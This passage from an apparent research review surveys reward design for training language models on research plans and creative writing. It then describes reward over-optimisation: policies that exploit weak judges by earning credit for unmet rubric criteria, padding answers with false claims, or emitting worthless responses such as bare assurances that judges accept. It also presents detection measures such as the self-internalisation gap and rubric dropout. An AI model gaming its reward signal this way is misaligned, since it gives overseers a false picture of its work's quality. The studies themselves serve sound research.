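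GRPO can turn a small penalty for an unusual approach into a large one. Suppose that seven of the eight plans in a group satisfy seven of ten criteria, and the eighth satisfies six because it solves one part of the problem differently. The average score is 0.6875 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the unusual plan gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. Missing one more criterion than the others therefore makes the policy much less likely to produce such a plan again.

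How often this happens depends on how many criteria are necessary. The experts rated 84% of them as at least likely to be necessary for a good plan. The remaining 16%, or between one and two in a typical rubric, were optional design choices, irrelevant points or, at worst, harmful requirements. This is reassuring for an automated procedure, but the ratings do not cover what the rubrics left out. A plan gets no credit for a valuable control experiment that the original researchers never considered, and it loses marks if it improves on the paper by replacing a step that the rubric requires.

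Wang and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that many of the criteria are too easy to guess. They had a language model decide whether each criterion could be inferred from the research goal alone. The model classified 31.3% of the machine-learning criteria that Goel and colleagues extracted as inferable, and 34.1% of those from preprints. Wang and colleagues argue that a policy can satisfy such criteria by paraphrasing the goal. The seven guidelines should prevent this, since a plan must also explain how it will meet each requirement, though a lenient grader might accept a paraphrase. Obeying stated constraints is also part of good planning.

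Their own method writes the question from a paper's aims and background, and checks the criteria against the paper's methods and experiments. This reduced the share of guessable criteria to 3.7%. But a criterion that nobody could infer from the goal may be something a good researcher would think of unprompted, or it may be a choice peculiar to that paper. Making criteria harder to guess can therefore make them less fair to other solutions. In a small test, Wang and colleagues trained one model on criteria written from the question alone and another on criteria that also drew on the paper's solution. The model trained on question-only criteria did slightly better, at 13.2% against 12.3% on method design and 10.2% against 9.3% on experimental design. Combining the two kinds of criteria worked best, at 14.2% and 10.5%.

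The difficulty grows when the policy has to choose the goal as well. *IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a handful of earlier papers and rewards it for finding a gap in them and proposing a way to fill it. The criteria come from a later paper that built on the same work. In a survey, 16 of the 20 researchers who responded were satisfied with the method's selection of the papers behind their ideas. But the same papers could have led to other ideas. One example in *IdeaAnchor* concerns training a model across many computers when some of them send faulty or malicious updates. Its criteria require the policy to identify a particular mismatch between theory and practice, and then to limit the size of updates according to the proportion of faulty computers. A proposal that addressed a different gap in the same papers would fail both criteria, however good it was.

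## Training on preferences between pieces of creative writing

Written criteria work even less well for fiction than for research plans, because a short-story prompt has many good answers and no single correct one. Developers who train models to write stories therefore rely mostly on pairwise preferences.

Fiction is easier to reward than research in one respect. A research idea that experts admire can fail when someone tests it, but no experiment can show that a story its readers loved was bad. Readers may change their minds on a second reading, and critics may disagree with them, but these are also judgements. The reward for a story therefore doesn't have to predict the result of a later test. It can still be wrong if the reward model mispredicts what readers like, or if readers like different things.

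### Predicting what readers like

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, took their labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes. They paired two stories only if the votes differed by at least a quarter and the more popular story had appeared later, since an early post has more time to collect votes. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until this was true of only half. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

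Cleaning the data mattered more than its quantity. A small reward model trained on over a million pairs that had not been corrected for length levelled off at 70% accuracy and was strongly biased towards longer stories. An 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the cleaned pairs picked the more popular story 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model that Fein and colleagues tested as a judge, did so 73% of the time.

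The reward model did much worse on new stories written by language models. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 British and American crowd workers to compare the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst for each prompt. The workers preferred the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. This is a weak result, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Stories by the same models probably differ less than stories by different Reddit users, and crowd workers may not share Reddit users' tastes. Fein and colleagues found many clever punchlines and unexpected twists in a sample of the winning Reddit stories.

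*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test of 1,133 items, each with one preferred story and three others. Random guessing would score 25%, and several dedicated reward models scored lower. GPT-4o scored 66.3%. The team's own reward model, StoryReward, which has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 100,000 pairs, scored 75.0%.

Existing reward models were less accurate when a person had written the preferred story and language models had written the others, so a policy trained on their scores would learn to write less like a person. They were generally better at recognising fluent prose than creativity or characterisation. Reward models also learned shortcuts. When Xia and colleagues first trained one to prefer human stories to model-written ones, it scored below 30% on their test, perhaps because it had only learned to spot human prose.

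StoryReward may still use this shortcut to some extent. It favours stories that mix very short and very long sentences, as human writers tend to, more strongly than the test's preferred stories warrant. The test can't fully expose the problem, because the human story is the right answer in 509 of the items. In another 394, language models ranked the stories and people only checked the ranking.

### Writing-Zero and the random reference

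In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues at Alibaba replaced the usual reward model with a judge model that writes out a comparison of two responses. After reading the request and both responses, the judge writes principles suited to the request, critiques the responses against those principles, and scores each from 0 to 10. It learned to do this from about 10,000 pairs of mostly Chinese writing. It received a positive reward when it gave the higher score to the response that people preferred, and a smaller one if the scores were less than two points apart.

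From each group of responses to one request, the algorithm picks one at random as the reference. The judge compares the others with it:

advantage of a response = +1 if its score beats the reference's score, otherwise −1

The method does not subtract an average or divide by a standard deviation. A group of 16 needs only 15 comparisons, whereas the round robin that Tong and colleagues used for research ideas would need 120. Making fewer comparisons means that each reward depends on luck, because a mediocre story earns +1 if the reference happens to be poor.

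To limit this, the algorithm discards a group if the absolute value of its total, divided by the group's size, exceeds 0.6. If the reference is the fifth best of 16 stories, four stories get +1 and twelve get −1, for a total of −8. Since 8/16 is 0.5, the algorithm keeps the group. If the reference is the third best, the total is −12, and the algorithm discards the group because 12/16 is 0.75.

Jia and colleagues applied the method to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had not been fine-tuned and to an in-house model that had already learned by imitation. They compared it against GRPO with an ordinary reward model. They tested the models on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on an in-house set of 211 requests, for which a separate reward model trained on human preferences scored the answers.

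| Policy | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| With ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| With pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| In-house model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| With ordinary reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| With pairwise judge (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The policy that scored highest on WritingBench had degenerated during training into producing largely unreadable gibberish. An average of 417 units of length per response went to explaining how well it had met the request, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero.

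People judged 166 pairs of responses from the in-house models. They preferred Writing-R1 to the model it started from in 47 pairs, preferred the starting model in 13, and called the other 106 equal. This is good evidence that training helped, although readers saw no difference in most cases. Writing-R1 won 28 comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, lost 18 and tied 120. That lead is small enough to be chance, so the human comparison doesn't establish that the pairwise judge is better than the ordinary reward model when training starts from a competent model.

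The pairwise judge agreed with people on 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary reward model, which had far more training data. Yet the pairwise judge produced the better policy from the untrained model. As with CycleReviewer, accuracy on ordinary text was a poor guide to how well the judge would work under optimisation. The algorithms also differed, so the judge may not be the only reason the policy was better.

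### When the best text breaks the rules

Many requests for creative writing come with conditions that a reader can check, such as a word limit or an exact opening sentence. A reward model trained on preferences may give a well-written response a high score even if it breaks these conditions. To prevent this, *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines signals from two models. One is a reward model that Tencent trained on 200,000 pairwise human preferences. The other is a language model that lists the request's conditions and passes a response only if it meets all of them.

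Averaging the two signals would let a brilliant response make up for a broken rule. Instead, RLMR subtracts a penalty from every response that fails the check, just large enough to push them all below the group's average:

penalty = (n × best failing score + n × margin − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of responses and k the number that fail. Suppose three responses score 7, 8 and 4, and the one that scores 8 exceeds the word limit. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4.

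| Response | Original score | Advantage without penalty | Score after penalty | Advantage after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, within the limit | 7 | +0.39 | 7 | +1.41 |
| Better, over the limit | 8 | +0.98 | 4 | −0.71 |
| Weak, within the limit | 4 | −1.37 | 4 | −0.71 |

The formula can also reward bad writing. If two responses score 9 but break a rule, and a third scores 3 and follows the rules, the penalty is 9 and the scores become 0, 0 and 3. The third response then gets an advantage of +1.41, the same as the good response in the table. If all the responses break a rule, RLMR discards the group.

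The results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model show why both signals are useful. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Reward | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Rule check only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.7% |

The human comparisons deserve more weight than the WritingBench scores, because WritingBench overrated gibberish in the experiment by Jia and colleagues. On 200 requests, with ties allowed, annotators preferred RLMR to the quality-only policy 45.5% of the time and to the policy trained on the average 33.5% of the time. The 72.75% win rate in the abstract equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%, which would be correct only if every comparison that RLMR didn't win was a tie.

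### A judge with screenwriters' preferences

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), also at Alibaba, had professional screenwriters choose between two continuations of a story in more than 4,000 pairs. The screenwriters gave no reasons, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each pair in both orders and explain its choice. They kept about 1,400 pairs on which Gemini agreed with the screenwriter both times, and trained a judge model to imitate those explanations. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, plus others on which several leading models agreed. The added pairs probably shift the judge's preferences away from the screenwriters' and towards those of language models.

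On 500 new pairs, the judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry reward model the same size as the judge. Guessing would give about 50%.

The team then used the judge to train a 72-billion-parameter writing model, with a random reference as in *Writing-Zero*. People compared its stories with those of other models on 300 prompts.

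| Trained writer compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A writer trained by standard GRPO with the Bradley–Terry reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The second comparison combines two changes, because the new writer also learned with a scheme that gave extra weight to confident mistakes. When only the reward differed, it still won 62.7% of the time. This is stronger human evidence for a judge that explains itself than *Writing-Zero* provides, but Li, Lei and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects the preferences of their particular annotators.

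Studies disagree on whether written reasons make a judge more accurate. They helped here, but in *LitBench*, Fein and colleagues found that they lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. The amount of data may explain the difference. *LitBench* had ten times as many human labels, enough for a reward model to learn readers' tastes directly. With only a few thousand labels, a judge may gain more from what a language model already knows about stories. The training also differed, since the *LitBench* judge that gave reasons was trained only to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations, without reinforcement learning.

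### One reward for many readers

A reward model that learns from many people's votes gives one score to each story, whoever is going to read it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) includes a proof that RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then greatly over-represent the majority. Suppose the starting model writes two kinds of story equally often and a share p of readers prefer the first kind. After training, the odds of the first kind are

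(p / (1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The table gives the share of outputs that are of the first kind.

| Readers who prefer the first kind | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

In practice β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so a slight majority can determine nearly everything the policy writes.

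If no kind of story has a majority, the winner can be one that nobody likes best. Suppose half the readers love grim stories and half love comic ones. Each reader values a favourite at 3 points, the opposite kind at −2 and a gentle domestic story at 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, lovers of grim stories choose a grim story over the domestic one 88% of the time, and lovers of comic stories do so 5% of the time. The average is 46%, so the domestic story narrowly beats the grim one, and it beats the comic one by the same margin. It wins because it is 3 points above the kind each reader dislikes and only 2 points below their favourite. If those gaps were equal, the votes would tie. With β at 0.1, a policy that began by writing all three kinds equally often ends up writing the domestic story about 68% of the time.

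In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found this division among real readers. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes and many published in literary magazines. The writers and three language models wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers and 131 people without training in creative writing then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

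When the models were given only instructions and examples, the writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned models on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. The lay readers preferred AI writing in both conditions, mostly citing flow and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives.

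This fine-tuning taught the models to imitate books and used no preferences as a reward, but the result still matters for choosing judges. A reward model trained on the lay readers' votes would have favoured the passages that the writers rejected more than four times out of five. Adding the writers' votes to the same pool would hardly help, because the lay readers outnumbered the writers by almost five to one.

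*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) studies how readers' preferences differ. It fits a separate model to each reader's choices in five collections of human and AI stories, then groups readers by the features that predict what they like. A developer could train a separate reward for each group, but each reward would need enough labels of its own, and the policy would need information about which group it was writing for. A developer could instead commit openly to one taste, as in a short-story experiment in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which collects new feedback from an expert during training.

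### Stories that grow alike

Even if readers agreed perfectly, a reward that scores each story separately would not measure how similar the stories are. A hundred excellent stories with the same plot and voice would all get high scores.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, measured how variety changes during training. They used four versions of OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters: the base model and the versions produced by each successive stage of training, which were imitation of good responses, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each version continued 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* and 330 from two less professional collections. The researchers cut off each story at four points between 40% and 90% of the way through and sampled five continuations each time. The figures below are for the *New Yorker* stories.

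| | Human | Base | Imitation | DPO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of style across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Unevenness of shifts between topics | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The values in the second row are low when a story's subject shifts by a similar amount from each sentence to the next, and higher when the story stays on one subject and then jumps to another. The writing also became less emotional. Conflict was the main emotion in about 20% of the human sentences, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Neutral sentences rose from 13% in the base model's text to 45% in the final model's, compared with 29% in the human text. The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whichever collection the story came from.

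Most of the fall in variance across stories came before preference training, during imitation, when the researchers also changed how they prompted the model. The variance among five continuations of a single opening is a cleaner measure, and it avoids the unfair comparison between one model and the many authors published in *The New Yorker* since 1945. This variance fell to 83% of the base model's after imitation and to about 40% after DPO, so on this measure preference training caused most of the fall.

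Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, since the base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors', which Li, Zhu and colleagues describe as sprawl. They make no claim about quality, because no readers judged the continuations. They also did not test what in the training caused the change, but they cite two possible explanations from other researchers: annotators tend to prefer familiar text, and the names and settings that recur in model-written stories come from preference data.

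A model trained to write predictably might also reward predictable writing when it serves as a judge, which would make the next policy worse. Nik Khah (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of 7-billion-parameter models. Imitation and DPO made the models' stories 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one family and 24% to 25% less in the other, as measured by a model from the other family. When the trained models served as judges, their preference for the more predictable of two stories grew by less than one percentage point, but they no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order.

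### What variety costs

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the easiest remedy, raising the sampling temperature so that a model chooses unlikely words more often, can't recover variety lost in training. Several groups have instead made variety part of the reward.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives each response in a group a reward of the form

reward = a × quality + b × gate × distance to the most similar response + penalties

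where a and b are fixed weights. The distance is a measure of difference in meaning, so a near-copy of another response earns almost nothing from this term. The gate is 1 if the response reaches a quality threshold set for that prompt, and 0 otherwise. Without it, a policy could collect the reward with irrelevant or malformed text, which is easily unlike everything else. The penalties cover excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting.

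The gate brings back the problem of taste, because an unusual story that the quality judge underrates earns no credit for being unusual, even though such stories are the most at risk of disappearing. But quality and variety need not always conflict. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that training on both produced better and more novel outputs than training on quality alone, on five benchmarks of creative writing and instruction following. This is probably because a policy that keeps producing varied outputs finds more good ones.

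*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains the model further on a varied collection of creative writing before applying a reward for diversity. This extra training weakens the model's ability to follow instructions. To recover that ability, the researchers keep only a proportion of the change that the training made to the model's parameters, and they have to find a proportion that preserves the new variety.

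A reward can measure closeness to one author's style instead of general appeal. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to estimate how similar two passages are in style, using 978 books by 489 authors. Passages from different books by one author counted as a match, and passages by different authors on the same subject as a mismatch, so that the judge couldn't rely on subject matter. For intermediate cases, a language model rewrote some of the sentences. Training lowered the average score that their chosen similarity model gave to pairs by different authors from 0.66 to 0.27, while the average for pairs by the same author went from 0.72 to 0.68.

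With this judge as the main reward, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy, with an average style score of 0.893. The same judge supplied both the reward and the score, so the figure may partly reflect habits that the judge scores highly but that don't sound like the author to a reader. The method also needed extra rewards for content and for finishing the story, because a story can score well on style without having a plot. The model learned each author's style from a single novel (Twain's from *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*), so the target was distinctive but narrow.

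## How models learn to exploit an automated judge

Detecting over-optimisation requires a second measure of quality that is not used in training. Collecting human comparisons at every stage of training would cost too much, so most researchers use a stronger model as the second measure, and their findings are only as reliable as that model.

### The shape of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in this way at OpenAI. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.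 Because the experiment treated the gold model's score as true quality, they could measure true quality as often as they liked.

They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Selection leaves the policy itself unchanged, but the chosen responses still differ from its typical ones, and the KL divergence measures by how much. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in true reward follows

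best-of-n: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the reward model becomes misleading. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, best-of-n selection gives these gains:

| Distance d | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −2.4 |

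The gain peaks at d = 5 and is gone at d = 10, after which the outputs are worse than without optimisation. In general, the gain peaks at a/2b and disappears at twice that distance. It declines more gradually under the formula for reinforcement learning, peaking at d = 2.7 and disappearing at d = 7.4 when a = 1 and b = 0.5.

These values only illustrate the shape. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n selection would take about 200 billion responses, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses, where d is about 2.4. The formula then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 responses, where d is about 3.2.

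Gao and colleagues suggest two main causes for the shortfall. The first is random error in the reward model. If the proxy reward equals the true quality plus an independent error of the same variance, a response that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, only 1 point above the mean in true quality. This kind of error slows progress, but it can't make quality fall. The fall probably comes from the second cause, which is responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where more length helps.

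### Larger reward models and more comparisons

A larger reward model made b smaller. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every reward model size, so a larger reward model helped by letting quality rise for longer.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the reward models, but training four times on the same ones did not. Wen and colleagues paid $6 for each expert comparison of research ideas, so 2,000 would cost $12,000. Research ideas may well require more, because the gold model's judgements were always consistent and experts often disagree.

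The KL penalty helped less than usually expected, because at any given distance from the starting model the true reward was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher reward, but both peaked at about the same distance.

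Methods that train no separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula fitted well, and quality still declined when training corrected for length.

All these curves measure only how badly a reward model predicts a verdict. If the gold model had overrated long answers, longer answers would have counted as better in the experiment.

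### Accurate judges that train worse writers

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a similar design for stories. Its gold model, a Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, was trained on the Reddit votes in *LitBench* and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The gold model then labelled story pairs to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict matched the gold model's verdicts more often than judges that answered at once.

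Each judge then trained a policy. The policy repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and direct preference optimisation made stories like the chosen one more likely. According to the gold model, the judges that gave no reasons produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, even though they were less accurate. The table shows the results when the policy and judges each had 4 billion parameters, as Elo ratings based on the gold model's comparisons.

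| Judge | Highest rating | Rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, trained on gold labels | 803 | 501 |
| Reasoning, not trained | – | 542 |
| No reasoning, trained on gold labels | 961 | – |

On the usual Elo scale, a fall from 803 to 501 means the late policy would lose to the earlier version about 85% of the time. Training had raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, yet by step 460 the policy trained with it was doing worse than the one trained with the untrained judge. Versions of the reasoning judge from partway through its training sometimes produced better policies than the most accurate version did.

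The comparison between the two kinds of judge may be unfair because the gold model, like the judges that did best, gives verdicts without reasoning. It was also trained by the same method as those judges, so it may share some of their errors. A limited check with a different judge model was inconclusive. This objection applies less to the benefit of size, at least among the judges that gave no reasons. Larger ones trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

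### Credit for criteria that an answer does not meet

The narrow questions in a rubric ought to make a weak judge harder to fool. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far this holds when a model is optimised against the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on medical and science questions, with a judge model checking each answer against the question's rubric. Half of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, and the other half used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

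Three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel that checked the same answers against the same rubrics but gave no training reward. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. From these they calculated

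exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

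The starting rates mostly reflect ordinary error. Even before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria. The increase is better evidence of exploitation, although part of it could have occurred because real improvements ran out and errors made up more of the new credit. The medical rate rose by about as much with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

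Other measures confirm that training with the weak judge went wrong. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, the policy went from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy, but the judge's scores did not show when to stop. Goel and colleagues saw the same divergence in research plans after about step 120.

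The lower rates under the strong judge are harder to interpret because the panel is not clearly a better judge. The strong judge matched human experts' marks on a separate set of answers about as well as the panel's members did. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be the panel's mistakes. Requiring all three models to reject a criterion reduces this risk, but all three can still make the same mistake.

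A language model then sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the judge had made. The research examples here are invented.

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the judge accepts some of them. It asks for a control group and a reason for choosing it, and the plan only names a control group.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers something that the answer never states. A plan says that it will measure accuracy, and the judge assumes that it will use new data to do so.
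- **Loose matches (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea or a mention of the topic. The criterion asks for a test of whether a method causes an improvement, and the plan discusses causes in general.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share of both judges' mistakes, and those shares hardly changed during training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent many mistakes of the first kind.

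### Faults that the rubric does not mention

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse work if the rubric leaves out something important. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they were not. Their scores without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows:

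| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that rubrics mostly list things to include. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and the team did not rebalance the rubrics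 to see whether the decline would stop.

However, the instructions for the judges without rubrics counted against the trained policy. These judges had to count false claims, score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate, and rate conciseness before giving an overall score. With a shorter prompt, they might have preferred the untrained policy less strongly. On HealthBench questions the overall score fell by only 0.24 points, perhaps because 22.5% of the weight in those rubrics is for avoiding faults.

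HealthBench also uses rubrics, so its scores rose under the strong judge and did not reveal this problem. A held-out judge that uses the same kind of criteria as the training judge can detect when the training judge applies its criteria poorly, but it may miss flaws that neither set of criteria covers.

Rubric training can still improve work. Goel and colleagues used a length limit and a grader that also looked for general flaws, and experts preferred the trained model's research plans. But the plans were less feasible, which fits the same pattern of adding components to satisfy criteria.

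### A stopping signal from the policy

Running three leading models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a measure that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalisation gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each question. Then they calculated how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

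gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative. Suppose the typical probability of a token is 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is then log 0.40 − log 0.50 = −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap close to zero means the policy answers much as it would if it could read the rubric.

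This works because the policy already does well when the rubric is in its prompt. The untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel under that condition, but training without the rubric in the prompt never raised its score above 0.38. The answers written with the rubric are therefore a good target, and they stayed good throughout training. A policy that learns tricks to raise its score from a weak judge moves away from that target, and the gap stops shrinking.

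In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best score. But the training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run. In medical runs with the weak judge and policies of three sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below the best. Continuing to the training judge's highest score gave a panel score between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best.

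The gap does not protect against an incomplete rubric. Its target is an answer written to satisfy the rubric, so faults that the rubric ignores do not affect the gap. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end, even though judges without rubrics preferred the untrained policy.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent over-optimisation during training by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria each time it scores a GRPO group. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This reduced reward hacking in policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters without lowering their scores on the kind of task they had trained on. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so the benefit came mainly from a smaller decline after the peak. Answers also stayed more varied late in training, when policies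 trained on the full rubric had started to repeat a template. The method cannot make up for criteria missing from the original rubric.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found a way to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. A list of the flaws is not enough to predict this. They trained a Qwen2.5 policy with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge model compared each response with the correct answer and supplied the only reward. A separate program checked which responses were correct.

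The researchers studied 14 known types of worthless response that some judges accept, such as stray punctuation or a bare assurance that the answer is right. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces such a response and the judge sometimes accepts it. So they multiplied the two rates:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses of this type × share of these that the judge accepts

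Here is an invented example with 256 responses per step, the number in the experiment.

| Type of response | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 30% | 3.1 |
| B | 1.2% | 60% | 1.8 |
| C | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |

The policy gets more than four times as many rewards per step from A as from C, so it should start exploiting A first, even though C looks like the judge's worst flaw.

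The untrained policy almost never produced any of these responses (19 in 174,760), so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its fine-tuning data at rates from 0.3% to 4%. They ran 36 training runs with seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the flaw with the highest exposure came first. The flaw the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them, and the flaw the policy produced most often in only two. In six further runs, the team planted two flaws, chosen so that the judge accepted the more frequent one less often, and the predictions recorded before training were correct for all six.

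As with stories, the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

A rule that rejected the flaw exploited first in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and then the model began exploiting another flaw. Exposure predicts only which flaw the model exploits first. In several runs, the model later switched to a flaw that the judge accepted more often.

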